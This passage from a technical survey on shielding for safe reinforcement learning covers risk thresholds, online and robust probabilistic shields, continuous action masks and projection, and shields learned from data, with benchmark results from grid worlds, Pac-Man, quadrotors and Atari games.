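All these methods depend on the model's probabilities. *ProSh* keeps a risk budget without a known model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned critic estimates the remaining risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget to models whose probabilities are each known only within a range.

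### Computing risks in advance or during use

The memoryless shield is still attractive for large problems, where even computing the risk of each action can take hours. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on *Pac-Man*. They learned from observation how the ghosts move, then computed the risk of being caught within ten steps. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects reduced the largest model from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They still had to analyse this smaller model in pieces, which took 269,426 separate calculations.

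The table shows the results over 300 training games per maze. Collecting a dot adds 10 points, each step subtracts 1, winning adds 500, and being caught subtracts 500.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without / with shield | Average score without / with shield | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% / 84% | −360 / 535 | 10 minutes |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% / 40% | −196 / 254 | 18 minutes |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% / 7% | −221 / −41 | 1 hour |
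| 27×25 | 4 | 0% / 0% | −129 / 340 | 5.5 hours |

The shield helped on every maze, but against three or four ghosts it rarely or never led to a win. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. They also simplified the problem by computing the risk from each ghost separately and then combining the results, which may have contributed to the losses. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man can escape the left ghost by going right and the right ghost by going left, so each risk looks low on its own, although no route avoids both.

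They also found that a shield does not have to cover every state. In a simulated warehouse, where forklifts could collide in narrow corridors, they shielded only the crossings nearest the crowded exit. Without a shield, the forklift completed its deliveries in 16% of runs. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

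Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, skip the advance computation and calculate risks only for the states just ahead. Their method suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor, for example, makes its next choice at the far end. While it drives there, the shield does the following:

1. It works out where the other agents could be when the robot arrives, and how likely each arrangement is.
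2. From these arrangements, it builds a small model that covers the next h steps after the arrival.
3. It computes the risk of each corridor that the robot could take next, and blocks those that are too risky compared with the safest.
4. If another agent makes a choice in the meantime and enough time remains, it repeats the calculation with the new information.

The last step matters because the first result is an average. Suppose entering a corridor is safe if the other robot turns left, which it does 90% of the time, and causes a collision otherwise. The average risk is 0.1, but once the other robot turns, the risk becomes either 0 or 1.

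Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, timing 200 calculations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes hardly affected the time, although it greatly increases the number of possible positions in the game. The computation time therefore depends mainly on how far the shield looks ahead, and much less on the size of the whole environment.

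With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost through a collision during learning. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded agent. The method is too slow for a robot that must react within milliseconds, but even a horizon of 30 steps is practical in a factory where each task takes minutes.

### Tempest and Minigrid Safe

Tempest is the shield software of Pranger and Könighofer. It computes risks in advance, and since 2026 a library called TempestPy has connected it to Python, the language in which most reinforcement-learning researchers work. The user has to supply four things:

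- **A model** of the environment, with its probabilities, in the modelling language PRISM. It needs only the features that matter for safety.
- **A property**, such as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.
- **A threshold**, for example 0.05. TempestPy stores the risk of every action, so the user can try another threshold without repeating the computation.
- **A translation function**, which turns each observation into a state of the model. This is the grounding function, and the user has to write it.

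The library then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. Writing the PRISM model is the hardest part for most users, so Pranger and Könighofer built Minigrid Safe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors, unreliable controls and moving opponents. For these worlds, the software generates the PRISM model automatically, and the user needs no translation function.

In one demonstration, an agent makes a crossing beside lava and has a 10% chance of sliding sideways on each slippery tile. Without a shield, it kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer trained masked PPO with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, five times each. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava, and it earned a high reward early in training with only a few accidents. The safety property had no time limit, which works here because an agent that has moved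 away from the lava can stay away, so its risk does not grow to 1 over time.

Pranger and Könighofer give no run times for either demonstration. They say only that the risk computation can be intensive and runs once before training. The worlds are small, so the results show that the tool is convenient but not how well it would scale to large problems. Tempest checks each action separately and assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, so a threshold of 0.01 does not limit the risk of a whole episode to 1%.

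### Choosing the threshold

Allowing a small probability of harm can open routes that a stricter shield blocks, as the delivery drone in the 5% wind shows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used Tempest to compute the drone's shields for a horizon of 20 steps. The shield with a threshold of 0 made the drone fly around a building, while the shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap where it had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. The two more permissive shields kept it slightly further from the buildings.

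Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than all the others, including the unshielded drone. Their shields blocked the most dangerous routes and still allowed the good one. A moderate threshold would not have this advantage on a map where the only short route is either completely safe or very dangerous.

The formal guarantee in this experiment is much weaker than it looks from the thresholds. Under Scarbro and colleagues' bound, a threshold of 0.03 permits a crash in up to 46% of 20-step flights, and 0.05 in up to 64%. The drone had no reason to take the maximum permitted risk at every step, because a crash also reduced its reward. An agent whose reward does not penalise harm might well do so.

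The threshold can also change during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient and tightening it when the agent approaches unsafe regions. Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress and restore the old setting once progress resumes. Neither rule accounts for the risk the agent has already taken, so an engineer who needs a limit for the whole run has to combine either rule with a risk budget.

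## Continuous states and actions

A steering command can be any number in a range, so a mask must describe the safe actions as a region rather than list them. For a single control, the region is an interval; for several controls, it is a shape in several dimensions. The policy network usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, from which the agent samples its action. A normal distribution gives every number nonzero density, so without a filter some samples fall outside the safe region.

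Suppose a robot drives along a corridor. Its steering command, between −1 and 1, moves it sideways by that many metres in one step. It has 0.3 metres of free space on the left and 0.5 on the right, and the uneven floor can push it up to 0.1 metres either way, so safe commands range from −0.2 to 0.4. The policy samples commands from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, so about 95% of its samples are unsafe.

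### Replacement, projection and masking

Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as an emergency manoeuvre or a random draw from the safe region. In this example, a random draw averages 0.1, whatever the agent proposed. Projection chooses the safe action nearest to the proposal, so a proposal of 0.9 becomes 0.4. Continuous masking maps the whole policy onto the safe region, so the agent chooses only among safe actions. With simple rescaling, 0.9 becomes 0.37.

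Replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding, so they don't change safe proposals. Rescaling changes nearly every action. For example, it turns a safe proposal of 0.3 into 0.19. A policy trained without the mask would therefore steer wrongly if the mask were added later.

### Why projection can stop learning

Projection maps every proposal above 0.4 to the same action, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. If the best command is 0.1, an accurate critic assigns the same value to proposals of 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent gets no signal to steer less. The problem is worst for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and learns from the slope of the critic, which is zero at 0.9. A policy that samples its actions does better, because about one in 21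 of its proposals lands inside the interval. With several controls, the agent loses information only in the direction perpendicular to the region's boundary, so it can still learn to move along the boundary.

The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If it is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions, but the learning algorithm has to differentiate through the projection, whose derivative at an unsafe action is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal return. The updates are also identical for policy-gradient methods that sample actions and use a critic that evaluates only states.

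In tests of TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, projecting actions in the environment usually worked better than projecting them in the policy, and several runs with projection in the policy never converged. An inaccurate critic may help when projection is in the environment, because the critic's estimate is not perfectly flat where the true value is flat.

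The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 1, proposing 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.25 and proposing 0.5 incurs 0.01, so the agent again has a gradient to follow. For projection in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict future penalties. With this critic or a simpler distance term in the loss, this method matched or beat projection in the environment with penalties, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. Penalties slightly hurt the performance of the sampling policies in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles.

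### Three continuous masks

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes three masks. All three require a convex safe region, meaning that every action on the straight line between any two safe actions is also safe.

The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre c of the safe region:

a′ = c + (λ_safe / λ_all)(a − c).

Here λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the safe region and the full action range. In the corridor, c is 0.1 and the distances are 0.3 and 0.9, so a proposed action of 0.9 becomes 0.1 + (0.3/0.9) · 0.8, or about 0.367. The mapping does not depend on the network's weights, so the policy gradient keeps its usual form, with the proposed action in the log-probability. A programmer can put the ray mask in the environment and leave PPO unchanged.

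The generator mask describes the safe region as a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments, called generators, around a centre. Three segments in a plane can form a hexagon, for example. The agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and the mask computes

a′ = c + Ga,

where the columns of the matrix G are the segments. In one dimension this is 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.37. If the agent's choice has mean μ and covariance Σ, the executed action is again normal, with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to μ is

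Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a′ − c − Gμ),

which reduces to the ordinary gradient if G is square and invertible. The number of generators has to stay the same in every state, because the network has a fixed number of outputs.

Both mappings have a slope of about 0.3 at 0.9, so the agent can still learn to steer less. But both require the proposal to lie between −1 and 1, and samples from a normal distribution can fall outside that range. The ray mask would turn a sample of 1.3 into 0.5, which is unsafe. The software therefore has to clip samples to the range first, which brings back some aliasing at −1 and 1.

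The distributional mask is the closest relative of the discrete mask. It sets the density to zero outside the safe region and divides the rest by the probability Z that the original policy gives to the region:

π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z for safe actions, and 0 otherwise.

In the corridor, Z is about 0.048. The masked policy's average action is 0.28, but its density is highest at 0.4, so an agent that always takes its most probable action takes the same action that projection would choose.

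The correct gradient is ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z. Stolz and colleagues left out the second term because they could not compute it for general regions. For a normal policy in one dimension, the correct gradient with respect to the mean is (a − 0.28)/σ², and the shortened one is (a − 0.9)/σ². If the agent samples 0.35 and does better than expected, the correct gradient is about +0.8, but the shortened one is about −6.1, which has the wrong sign. With an exact critic, these errors would cancel on average in a plain policy-gradient update, because advantages average to zero. The cancellation fails in practice because real critics are inexact and PPO reuses each sample for several updates.

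### Benchmark results

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO ten times per method on four simulated tasks. In Seeker, a point must reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two quadrotor tasks require stable hovering, and Walker2D simulates a two-legged robot with a limit on its total motor power. The table gives the average return after training and, in the last row, the safe region's average share of the action space.

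| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |
| Safe share | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |

Replacement did as well as masking for the quadrotors but much worse in the other two tasks. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the safe region is not too small. Walker2D has the smallest safe region but the widest gap, so it does not fit this pattern. It is unclear which of the two masks did better on Walker2D, because their returns varied by about 990 and 700 points.

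The unmasked Walker2D agent failed because each breach of the power limit ended the episode. With the limit switched off, PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions stayed within the limit.

In Walker2D, where the safe region never changes, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as unmasked PPO, and training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, because it draws each action by a random walk through the safe region, and the number of steps in the walk grows with the cube of the number of controls.

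### Later work on continuous masks

*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) restores the missing gradient term. If the safe region is a box and the policy samples each control independently, Z has an exact formula as a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For other convex regions, the method approximates Z using a box just inside or just outside the region. To draw an action, it samples from the original policy up to 100 times and starts the random walk only if every sample is unsafe. The corridor policy would need about 21 samples on average to find a safe action. *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Karunasena and colleagues, 2023) derives the same correction for resampling from large discrete sets.

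The correction made a large difference in two Seeker tasks and a quadrotor task. Without it, agents usually failed to learn or stalled, except that PPO on the quadrotor did slightly better without the correction for one of the two kinds of region. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the uncorrected mask performed respectably. This may be because those experiments tuned PPO separately for each mask, whereas the later ones reused settings tuned for the unmasked algorithm.

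The 2025 method also handles safe regions made up of several separate pieces, such as steering left or right around a pillar. It chooses a piece with probability proportional to the policy's probability mass there, then samples within it. The published entropy formula for this case mistakenly sums the pieces' entropies without weighting them by their probabilities, so an implementation needs to include the weights.

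*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the ray mask to training that differentiates through a simulator. One way it approximates the centre of the region is to draw a line through the region at right angles to its boundary and take the midpoint. *CAMEL* (2025) uses a language model to suggest bounds on the action, but applies them only part of the time so that the agent can learn to act outside bad bounds. This can help learning but does not guarantee safety.

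### Discrete choices with numerical parameters

Some agents choose a kind of action and then a number, such as "turn" with an angle or "drive" with a distance. A filter for these mixed actions can first mask the discrete choice and then restrict the number. If no number is safe for a kind of action, the filter has to remove that kind of action.

Ehrhardt, Heesch and Niggemann (2026), in *Knowledge- and Gradient-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Parametrized Action Markov Decision Processes*, use rules in Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if–then statements, to remove inapplicable actions and narrow the parameter ranges of the others. A gradient method then searches for the best parameter value. The program records which rules it used, so an engineer can see why it removed an action. The agent learned from fewer samples and earned more reward than earlier methods for mixed actions.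 But the rules may be incomplete, so they do not guarantee safety.

### Where the safe region comes from

The corridor interval came from a small reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach. Stolz and colleagues use the same analysis for the quadrotors. They start from a control invariant set, the continuous counterpart of a winning region. An optimiser then looks for the largest region of actions that keeps all reachable states inside this set after one step and within the safety limits during the step. Without the second condition, a fast drone could pass through a thin wall between two checks.

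Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so the program overestimates them. The resulting action region may leave out some safe actions, but it contains no unsafe ones. Computing the region can account for most of the time that masking adds. In Seeker, training took 0.7 hours with the generator mask and less than 0.05 hours without it, mainly because the program had to compute a new region at every step.

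A theorem prover can instead establish a condition that holds for all speeds and distances, as in Fulton and Platzer's method. Suppose a car must stop within d metres, brakes at up to B and chooses an acceleration a every T seconds. At speed v, the choice is safe if

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (a/B + 1)(aT²/2 + vT),

provided the car does not come to a halt within the T seconds. The right-hand side is the distance covered during this step plus the braking distance afterwards. At 10 metres per second, with B = 5 and T = 0.1, a car with 11 metres left may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 12 metres left, it may accelerate at up to about 4.7 metres per second squared. Evaluating the formula takes almost no time, but someone has to find and prove it first.

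The third approach divides the state space into a grid and runs the backward computation for finite games on its cells. The guarantee holds only if each cell counts as unsafe whenever any point in it is unsafe, and if its list of next cells includes every cell that the system could reach from any point in it.

Suppose the cells in the corridor are 0.2 metres wide and the robot is somewhere in the cell centred on its original position. It may be up to 0.1 metres left or right of the centre, so the safe interval shrinks from [−0.2, 0.4] to [−0.1, 0.3]. A program that checked only the centre would allow 0.4 and could drive the robot into the wall. Brorholt and colleagues fill in their grid by simulating from sample points in each cell, which gives strong statistical evidence of safety but no hard guarantee.

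Smaller cells block fewer safe actions but quickly become too numerous. With ten cells per dimension, the 2D quadrotor's six-dimensional state space has a million cells, and the 3D quadrotor's twelve-dimensional one has a trillion.

### Verification-guided shielding

Even after a shield is built, using it to check every action can be slow. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this delay by proving in advance where a trained network needs no shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 PPO agents on each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler one, Particle World, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found inputs for which each of them would choose an unsafe action.

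The method works as follows:

1. A sampling program splits the space of possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that may be unsafe.
2. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, tries to prove that the network acts safely throughout each apparently safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
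4. During use, the shield runs only when the current input falls in one of these larger regions.

In Particle World, episodes with a permanent shield took 31 to 40 times as long as episodes without one, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. With verification, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and episodes took 13 to 21.5 times as long as without a shield. Verification took about two hours per network. In the second task, a robot with distance sensors, episodes took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long with a permanent shield and 1.5 to 3.6 times as long with a part-time one. For this task, Corsi and colleagues saved time by using the sampling program instead of the verifier, so the result is only probably safe. The robot could also hit an obstacle that lies between two sensor beams.

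The proofs apply to one fixed set of network weights. Another training update could make the network unsafe in a region that Marabou has already verified as safe, so the method suits a finished policy better than one that is still exploring.

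## Shielding when the environment model is missing or wrong

Almost every shield described so far needs someone to supply a model of the environment, or at least reliable limits on what the environment can do. An agent can learn a model from its own experience, but it finds out how often an action does harm only by taking that action, and the shield needs the model beforehand to prevent the harm. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that some approximate knowledge of which actions are unsafe is necessary if the allowed actions depend on the state.

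The first data must therefore come from a simulator, records of earlier operation, a hand-written worst-case model, or accidents during training. The source matters as much as the guarantee, because a guarantee that starts after data collection does not cover accidents during it.

### What 20 successful trials show

Suppose a robot has crossed an icy footbridge 20 times without falling. If the probability of a fall is q, the chance of 20 successful crossings is (1 − q)²⁰, which is 5% when q is 0.139. At 95% one-sided confidence, the probability of a fall could therefore still be as high as about 14%.

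A shield that uses a point estimate, the observed frequency of falls, estimates the risk as zero and allows the crossing under any threshold. If the true rate is 14%, the robot will fall about 140 times in the next 1,000 crossings. A cautious shield assumes a 14% risk and blocks the crossing under a threshold of 5%. It would allow the crossing only after 59 trials without a fall, and those trials are risky too. Even if the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of at least one fall in 59 crossings is 45%.

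### Rebuilding the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of August 2026, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Their method alternates between learning and rebuilding the shield:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all transitions counted so far. At the start there are none.
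2. Compute the lowest achievable risk of each action over the next 100 steps. Allow every action with a risk of at most 5%. If a state has no such action, allow those within 1 percentage point of the safest.
3. Train the agent with Q-learning for 1,000 episodes and count every transition. In 95% of steps, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. In the other 5%, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
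4. Return to step 1.

They compare three estimators for the first step:

- **MAP** (maximum a posteriori) gives a single probability. It adds imaginary trials to the real ones, in these experiments nine for each possible result.
- **PAC** (probably approximately correct) gives an interval, the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/δ_T)/2n) after n trials. Here δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition.
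- **LUI** (linearly updating intervals) starts with a wide interval that counts as 5 to 10 imaginary trials, and narrows it as data arrive.

For the footbridge, the estimators give very different results. The table uses a LUI interval that starts at 0–100% with a weight of 10, and a total PAC error of 10% divided among 1,000 transitions.

| Estimator | Probability of a fall after 20 successes | Successes needed to reach 5% |
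|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 1 |
| One-sided 95% limit | up to 14% | 59 |
| MAP | 24% | 162 |
| LUI | up to 33% | 190 |
| PAC | up to 50% | 1,981 |

A robust shield uses the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow, and an optimistic shield uses the least dangerous. Only PAC has a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data. The LUI interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. After 1,000 trials of an action that fails half the time, the LUI interval is about 1 percentage point wide, but the observed frequency has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the interval will often miss the true value. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues still use robust LUI as their default. In their tests, robust PAC sometimes failed to become precise enough.

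A robust shield blocks an action either because the data show that it is dangerous or because there are hardly any data on it. This is why the agent explores by choosing at random among all actions. If it also obeyed the shield while exploring, it might never collect the missing data, and a harmless action could stay blocked forever. In a test of this stricter rule, agents eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of five environments they missed better routes.

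With this exploration, the method cannot guarantee safety during training, because a random choice can be a dangerous action that the shield has correctly learned to block. The first shield may also protect very little. Without data, a robust shield rates nearly every action as dangerous, so it falls back to allowing any action rated within 1 percentage point of the safest, which includes every action when all are rated equally dangerous.

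The measured results are better than this suggests. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In most environments, the shielded agent broke the safety rule during training about as often as an agent with an oracle shield computed from the true probabilities. The shield made the largest difference in Crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, and in Gravity, where it collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The table shows the final policies.

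| Environment | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity | adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity | oracle | 19.86 | 4.5% |

In Gravity, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the oracle shield, but the agent received less than half as much reward because it didn't know the probabilities. Extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

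The robust shield's extra caution did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must keep its distance from another, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. The robust shield then kept the agent on this route, although a less explored one might have been safer. An optimistic shield lets the agent try the alternatives.

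Rebuilding the shield more often had no consistent effect. When updates came every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the reward rose from 57 to 79 in one environment but fell from 5 to −11 in another, where the share of unsafe episodes also doubled.

### A guarantee for every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect the data before the agent starts to learn. Their robust shield, from June 2026, uses a model in which each action has a set of possible transition probabilities. They calculate as if an opponent chose from each set to make the agent break the rule.

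The sets are estimated from samples of every action in every state. The Clopper–Pearson formula, an exact version of the footbridge calculation, gives an interval for each transition's probability. All the intervals must be correct at once, so each is allowed only a small part of the permitted error. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the failure rate after 20 successes could still be as high as 41%, instead of 14%.

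The program then computes a bound β(s) on the risk from each state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible and the opponent as harmfully as possible. For unsafe states, β is 1. For all others,

β(s) = min over actions a of [max over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) β(s′)].

With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. The program gives each next state its minimum probability and then hands out what is left, starting with the most dangerous state. Here is an example with three next states:

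| Risk from the next state | Interval | Point estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The action's risk is 3.2% under the point estimate and 8.5% in the worst case. A 5% limit would allow the action under the point estimate but block it in the worst case.

During training, the agent has a risk budget for the whole run, as in the group's earlier method for known models, but the average of the next budgets must now stay within the current budget for every choice from the set. For example, if the robot at the footbridge has a budget of 0.10 and the failure rate could be as high as 0.14, it can cross with a probability of at most about 0.7 and must otherwise take a safe detour.

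Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit, starting from the agent's first training step. They also prove that the shield permits, at least approximately, every policy that is safe for all models in the set, so it is no stricter than the data require. The sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, so the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence.

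Sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the engineer has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or the smallest probability that any of them can have. If that minimum is 5% and 59 trials of an action all give the same result, the engineer can rule out a second result with 95% one-sided confidence. This confidence level applies to that action alone.

The guarantee covers the agent's training but not the sampling that comes before it. In the experiments, a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, including fatal actions. Sampling these actions is harmless in a simulator, but the resulting confidence applies only to the simulator's probabilities. If the simulated bridge is less icy than the real one, more samples increase confidence in an estimate that is wrong for the real bridge.

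Shields can also be computed from records of earlier operation. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen compute worst-case shields from intervals learned from a fixed dataset, and the adaptive shield builds on their construction. Learning from records requires no new accidents, but the intervals stay wide for actions that the records rarely contain.

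Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*. With small and medium samples, agents using a shield based on point estimates earned high rewards but often failed to meet the safety requirement. The robust shields met it, but they greatly reduced reward when data were scarce. When data were plentiful, they performed nearly as well as a shield with the true model. In one *Pac-Man* variant, small samples produced no usable shield because even the safest policy exceeded the safety limit in the worst case.

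Without the proof, these tests could not have established that the robust shields were safe. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the experiments had three runs. By the footbridge calculation, even 45 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 6%.

### REVEL and verified symbolic policies

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, an older method that avoids accidents by starting with a safe controller. It works with continuous states and actions. The engineer supplies a worst-case model, which gives all states that may follow each action, and a simple controller g with a proof that g is safe under this model. The proof consists of a set of states φ. This set contains the starting states and no unsafe states, and g never leaves it.

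The agent's policy combines g with a neural network f. It executes the network's action if every possible next state lies in φ, and otherwise the action of g. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the network to imitate g.
2. Improve the network with policy gradients. The combined policy stays safe because g and φ do not change.
3. Construct a new controller that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible, and prove that it is safe. The controller consists of linear rules for different regions of the state space, which makes the proof manageable.

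REVEL never has to verify the network itself. This is its main practical advantage, because the best verification tools of the time could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

Every policy that REVEL uses during training, including the first, is provably safe as long as the worst-case model is right. A second theorem bounds how far the controllers' average performance can fall short of the best, but it assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is true of few control tasks. The bound also loosens the more often g has to take over, because the network learns nothing useful from those steps.

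The evidence for REVEL's performance gains is only empirical. REVEL did better than a fixed shield in four of ten control tasks. Two methods without a shield broke the safety rule in eight of the ten, and one of them averaged 9,906 violations per run in a pendulum task. REVEL's main drawback was computing time, since updating the controller took between 74% and 97% of the training time in eight tasks.

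REVEL improves its shield but never corrects its model of the environment, which Anderson and colleagues name as a limitation. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues mention that some later shields adapt to changes in the environment, but these still need the equations that describe it.

### Shields from learned automata

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts without any model, and its first shield allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, a program arranges the recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree. It then merges branches whose continuations do not differ significantly, producing an automaton with transition probabilities. From this automaton, the Tempest software computes a new shield that looks two steps ahead.

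During training, an action without data counts as harmless because the agent could not explore otherwise, but the final shield treats it as a violation.

Tappler and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning in 24 slippery grid worlds with pits. In medium-sized worlds where the best route ran close to the pits, agents with learned shields began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest worlds of this type, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. The shield made hardly any difference in the smallest worlds, or in worlds where the pits were further from the best route.

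These safety benefits have all been measured but not proved. The learned automaton approaches the true model only as data grows without limit, and Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must experience some violations. The 2026 adaptive shield uses the same cycle of learning and rebuilding. Unlike the automata method, it must be given the possible transitions in advance, which lets it put an interval around each transition's probability.

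### Looking ahead in a neural world model

Automata and probability tables are impractical for an agent that sees only images. Such an agent can instead use a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. Latent shielding used a world model to simulate about 15 steps ahead. Longer simulations are unreliable because prediction errors accumulate.

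*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. The method uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system with a world model, and needs labels for unsafe states. For each proposed action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures of 15 steps. Additional networks called safety critics estimate the danger beyond that point. The shield allows the action if at least 99% of the futures look safe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action.

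The theory guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk over n steps if two conditions hold. The world model's error in each step, measured as total variation distance, must be at most ε/n in every state, and the shield must simulate at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) futures. With the ε of 0.09 from the experiments and n = 30, the permitted error per step is 0.003, and 512 futures give a confidence of only about 75%.

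Nobody can check the condition on the model's error when the model is a neural network that predicts images. When the model is a table of probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many trials are enough to meet the condition. If each state has four actions and each action has four possible results, about 11 million trials of each action in each state are enough to keep the error within 0.003 with 95% confidence.

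The shield was tested on five Atari games, with one run of 10 million steps per game. The table gives the number of violations during training, with a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 for comparison.

| Game | DreamerV3 | Lagrangian version | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
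| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game without noticeably lowering the best score in any. But most games still had tens of thousands of violations, and Goodall and Belardinelli say there are few guarantees early in training, when the world model, the critics and the backup policy are still being trained.

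The shield in *RECREG* (October 2026) simulates the agent switching to the backup policy after the proposed action, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 shield simulates it following its usual policy. In *Seaquest*, under two safety rules with five runs each, the *RECREG* shield earned more reward than the 2023 shield and a Lagrangian method, with a low violation rate. Its guarantee for image-based tasks also depends on an accurate world model.

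### Convergence when the shield changes

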